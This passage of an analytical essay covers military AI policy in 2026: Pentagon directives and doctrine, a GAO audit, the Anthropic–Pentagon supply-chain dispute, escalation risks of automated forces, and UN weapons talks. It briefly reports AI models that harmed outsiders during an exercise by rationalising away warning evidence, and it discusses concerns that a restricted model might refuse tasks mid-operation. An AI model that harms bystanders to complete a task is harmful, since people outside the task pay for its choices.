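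The objection also overlooks that a model can be dangerous without planning to take over. The models in the 2026 incidents had no such plan. They harmed outsiders while trying to finish an exercise, because they explained away the evidence that should have stopped them. A model like that would never seek out a missile, but it could misuse one its commander had given it.

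## What governments, armed forces and AI companies have decided

Government rules and the AI supplier's terms determine whether a commander may let a general-purpose model control a missile. Both were in dispute in 2026, most visibly in the United States.

### American policy since 2023

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Horowitz told reporters when it came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

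A developer's main obstacle is that senior officials must review the weapon before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense requires a new review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from what the officials approved. AI companies release new general models several times a year, so a weapon that ran on one would either need frequent reviews or keep using an outdated model.

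In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that points towards less human involvement. In it, he tells officials to eliminate bureaucratic barriers and foresees AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that the strategy had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. That claim seems too strong, since leaving a requirement out of a strategy doesn't cancel a directive, and press reports from June and September still describe the requirement as current policy.

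In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Initiates actions" is vague, because it covers both an AI system that points a satellite at a suspicious road and one that launches a missile. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It doesn't authorise automatic attacks, though it was clearly written in the expectation that somebody will want to carry them out.

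A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Phalanx gun already fires without anyone approving the shot, so the statement can be true only if shooting down a missile doesn't count as a critical operational decision.

On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A group of drones that an officer can watch and call back would meet that definition, even if the officer didn't approve any individual attack. The memorandum doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment, but it doesn't require the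 Pentagon to drop the phrase.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and there seems to be no public report of its release since, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy has become looser. When the text appears, the list of weapons exempt from senior review will deserve more attention than the wording on human judgment, because the list determines what the armed services can field without senior officials' approval.

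### A command for drones

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A one-page memo of 30 November sets the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

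The command would be a four-star headquarters led by a person, although its name suggests one run by machines. Its approved mission is to unite the military's scattered drone efforts and to build and sustain cheap unmanned equipment quickly. The published parts of the memo don't give software any authority over forces.

Creating such a command requires legislation. The project's leaders planned to confer with Congress by the end of December, but they also wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no law passed. The command could affect how much control the military gives to software, because it will have less reason to wait for slow tests if Congress and the secretary judge it by how many drones it fields. But under the memo, the services must also create career fields for robotics, and trained specialists are better able to notice when a system goes wrong.

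### What the auditors found

An institution's rules are poor evidence of what its people do. The best recent check on American practice is a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO compared ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, with six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 memo. The principles call for verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

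KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, which at least means their teams had looked for risks.

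Ten projects are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The staffing figures don't depend on a sample. The division that helps teach the principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, or one for every 100 projects. According to the GAO, the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest.

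Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles were issued in a memo, not a department instruction, so a team that ignores them breaks no binding rule. The directive on autonomous weapons is stronger, but it can't guarantee good practice either. Reviewers had a formal role in targeting in the Iran campaign, but they didn't stop the strike on the school in Minab.

Practice can also be stricter than the rules. The directive has allowed autonomous weapons with senior approval for years, yet an official said in June 2026 that a human operator had always been in the loop. But a commander can abandon a voluntary practice at any time without telling anyone.

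### What Anthropic refused

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic also tried to set limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic refused to support domestic surveillance because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights, but its stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was only that AI is not yet reliable enough, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models could in principle remove the objection to weapons. Many military uses fell outside these refusals. For example, the armed forces used Claude in the Iran campaign, where people were supposed to approve every target.

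After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws. He and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. The Pentagon's more serious argument was that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

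Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of the company as a supply chain risk, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it.

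On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already prevented it from performing tasks that government users requested, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. It concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

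The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence contract work, while the wider bans remain blocked. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering asking the full appeals court to review it.

The Pentagon is right that a weapon that might refuse to fire is a bad weapon. If a model controlled a ship's defences, a refusal at the wrong moment could kill the crew. That is also a reason not to connect such a model to the ship's guns. Anthropic's objection was about reliability, and removing the restrictions would make refusals rarer without making the model better at telling a bus from a truck. The court only had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier it considered undependable, not whether Claude is fit to control weapons.

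The June memorandum turns the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The speed limits on SpaceX's satellite terminals in Ukraine show why an army would want this. But it also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault or an unlawful use can't switch the model off on its own authority.

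### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI limits where its models run. Scout AI builds models to direct armed vehicles and drones, and relies on a commander to approve the plan.

| Company | What it limits | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use in fully autonomous weapons | Proposing targets that people approve |
| OpenAI | Where the model runs | Choosing targets from a data centre |
| Scout AI | Starting without an approved plan | Attacks under that plan without further approval |

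Anthropic's limit on use is the hardest to enforce by contract, because a company can rarely see what the military does on a classified network. The company can train the model to refuse, as Anthropic did, but the military then gets the unexpected refusals that worried the appeals court. A limit on where the model runs is easier to verify, because someone has to install the model on the drone, but it mainly rules out uses that were already impractical. None of these terms binds a competitor, and a military that objects to all of them can download an open-weight model.

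### "Our adversaries won't care"

British officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Other NATO countries are debating looser constraints. The American memorandum claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The new targeting doctrine cites speed and rivals as justification.

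Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Rivals will let AI systems attack without human approval.
2. A force that does so will act faster than one that waits for people.
3. The faster force will win, or at least avoid a defeat that would be worse than the machines' mistakes.
4. No arrangement that keeps people in charge can make up for the lost speed.

If all four are true, a government that wants to survive has to remove human approval too.

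There is decent evidence for the first premise in the case of individual weapons. Russia apparently sent drones without an operator's link to choose their own aim points in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine says it has tested fully autonomous attacks. There is no comparable evidence that any country lets a general model command forces. The memorandum gives no example of either use. Each side can also cite the other's preparations to justify its own, which would help make the prediction come true.

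The share of time a force saves by removing human approval depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a strike takes 120 minutes from first sighting to launch, including five for an officer's approval. Removing the approval saves about 4% of the time. If software cuts the other 115 minutes to ten, those five minutes become a third of the total. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as armies automate the other steps, even if nobody planned it.

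The third premise is true of only some fights. Speed decides whether a ship stops a missile. It matters less in a campaign where the supply of aircraft and ammunition limits the number of attacks, and a fast attack on the wrong building can lose a government its allies. The British official also overlooks that armies want a person in the loop for their own sake, whatever the enemy thinks. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado killed two airmen on its own side.

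The last premise is the weakest. A force can choose targets in advance, launch guided drones at them within a set area and time, and switch on automatic defences when an attack begins. The machine then makes only the decisions that can't wait for a person.

### Seconds and weeks

The American directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack is one with more incoming weapons than the defenders could handle one by one. The argument that human decisions are too slow is correct for these cases.

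The need for speed that justifies automatic interceptors doesn't extend to a decision to start or widen a war. The United States had built up its list of Iranian targets over decades before it attacked in February 2026, and nobody had to order that campaign within seconds. Even when an enemy strikes first, interceptors can fire automatically while the government takes an hour or a week to decide how to respond, and good defences should make it easier to wait.

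A surprise attack on the command system is the hardest case, because leaders may fear that they won't be able to respond later. Governments address this fear by keeping some forces where the enemy can't easily find them, such as missile submarines at sea, and by deciding in advance who takes over if the leaders are killed. Both measures cost money, but they give people more time to decide, which a faster computer can't do.

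### Two fast forces

If a government gives up human approval to keep pace with a rival that has done the same, the two sides' systems would react to each other, and a small clash could become a large one before officers on either side understood what was happening.

Suppose two opposing sides each have a system that responds to an attack in ten seconds. Each system is designed only to match the enemy's last attack, but it overestimates the size of that attack by 20%. Officers need five minutes to notice, confer and order a halt. By then the systems have launched 30 responses between them, and the last is about 237 times as large as the first attack, although neither side wanted or programmed escalation. If an officer had to approve each response and took five minutes, there would have been only one response in that time, 20% larger than the first attack.

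Real exchanges would usually be slower because weapons take time to arrive. A drone that flies 10 km at 20 metres a second needs more than eight minutes, which gives people a chance to step in. But systems that react to launches or preparations rather than hits don't have that delay, and the argument from speed is an argument for reacting early.

Stock markets have had a milder version of this. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to each other, and soon recovered most of the loss. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. An exchange can make every trader pause at once, but nobody has the power to make two armies do so.

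An armed force can still limit its own systems. If a system in the example may not use more than twice the force of the original attack without human approval, it stops 40 seconds into the exchange, before the fourth response. This limit works even if no officer is available to intervene. It should apply to weapons that strike the enemy's territory, but it would be dangerous for missile defences, which have to fire as often as the attack requires.

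Automation could also calm some crises, because a government that loses ten drones is under less pressure to retaliate than one that loses ten pilots. This is a good argument for unmanned equipment, but the benefit remains if people keep control of the decision to retaliate.

### What Geneva agreed

If each country automates mainly because it expects others to, an agreement could help all of them. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

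In September 2026 an expert group finished three years of work on a draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the draft says human control and judgment are needed to comply with international law, and restricts weapons that can't comply. The group removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States. It also removed the design and development of weapons, so the draft covers only later stages.

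The Washington Post, as summarised by IANS, reported that an earlier text also required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, and that this requirement was deleted. It is the deleted provision most relevant to general models in headquarters, because it would have covered software that proposes targets for people to strike. Most of the draft concerns weapons that act without people.

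The main question for the treaty's review conference in November was whether to start negotiating binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and around 100 countries supported having binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, wording they chose after Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). A group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee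 of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

Russia and the United States both maintain that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor reported in March 2026. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on these weapons in December 2024, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In November, Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day.

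Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("The killer robots are already here"), citing the Guardian, reports that China expressed support for, or at least openness to, a new protocol. American delegates said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. China's support may commit it to little. Its 2018 paper for the same talks described the weapons in question as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, and few armies would want to buy such weapons.

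According to the same account, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, although it also describes European and NATO states as open to a protocol. Perhaps they would accept one with weak obligations. American diplomats reportedly looked for a compromise, while other diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith.

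In September, 76 states backed treaty negotiations, including 70 members of the convention (55% of its membership). In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The convention requires consensus, so Russia can block negotiations there however large the majority. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as the countries that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have never joined that ban.

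Opponents of new rules reasonably point out that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and places duties on states and people, whatever software they use. But it doesn't specify how much testing or human supervision is enough, which is what the deleted words on predictability and reliability were about. A rule requiring human approval would also be hard to verify, however diplomats worded it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update can let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day attack without it the next. A limit on something visible, such as weapons designed to hunt people or the number of drones one unit may launch, would be easier to check than a promise about who approves each attack.

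### Promises about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of any use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them.

The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 statement also covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. A president who personally decided to launch would therefore keep the narrower promise even if the warning and the list of options came from an AI model. Petrov's superiors would also have made the decision themselves if the false alarm had reached them as a confirmed attack.

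American guidance from October 2024 used the broader wording and barred agencies from removing people from those steps. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the policy that this guidance belonged to, along with "associated guidance", so the public can no longer cite the rule as current policy. A defence act from December 2024 still states the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. The replacement policy, which includes a classified annex, may also repeat the older rule, so the rescission doesn't mean that the United States now plans to automate nuclear decisions.

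No outsider can inspect a nuclear command system to check these promises. They are still worth having, because each of these governments has a strong interest in keeping them. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office and be in as much danger from a false alarm as the enemy. Governments have a much weaker interest in keeping human control over a drone that attacks trucks, which may be why those that promise human control of nuclear weapons still refuse to make a binding promise about such drones.
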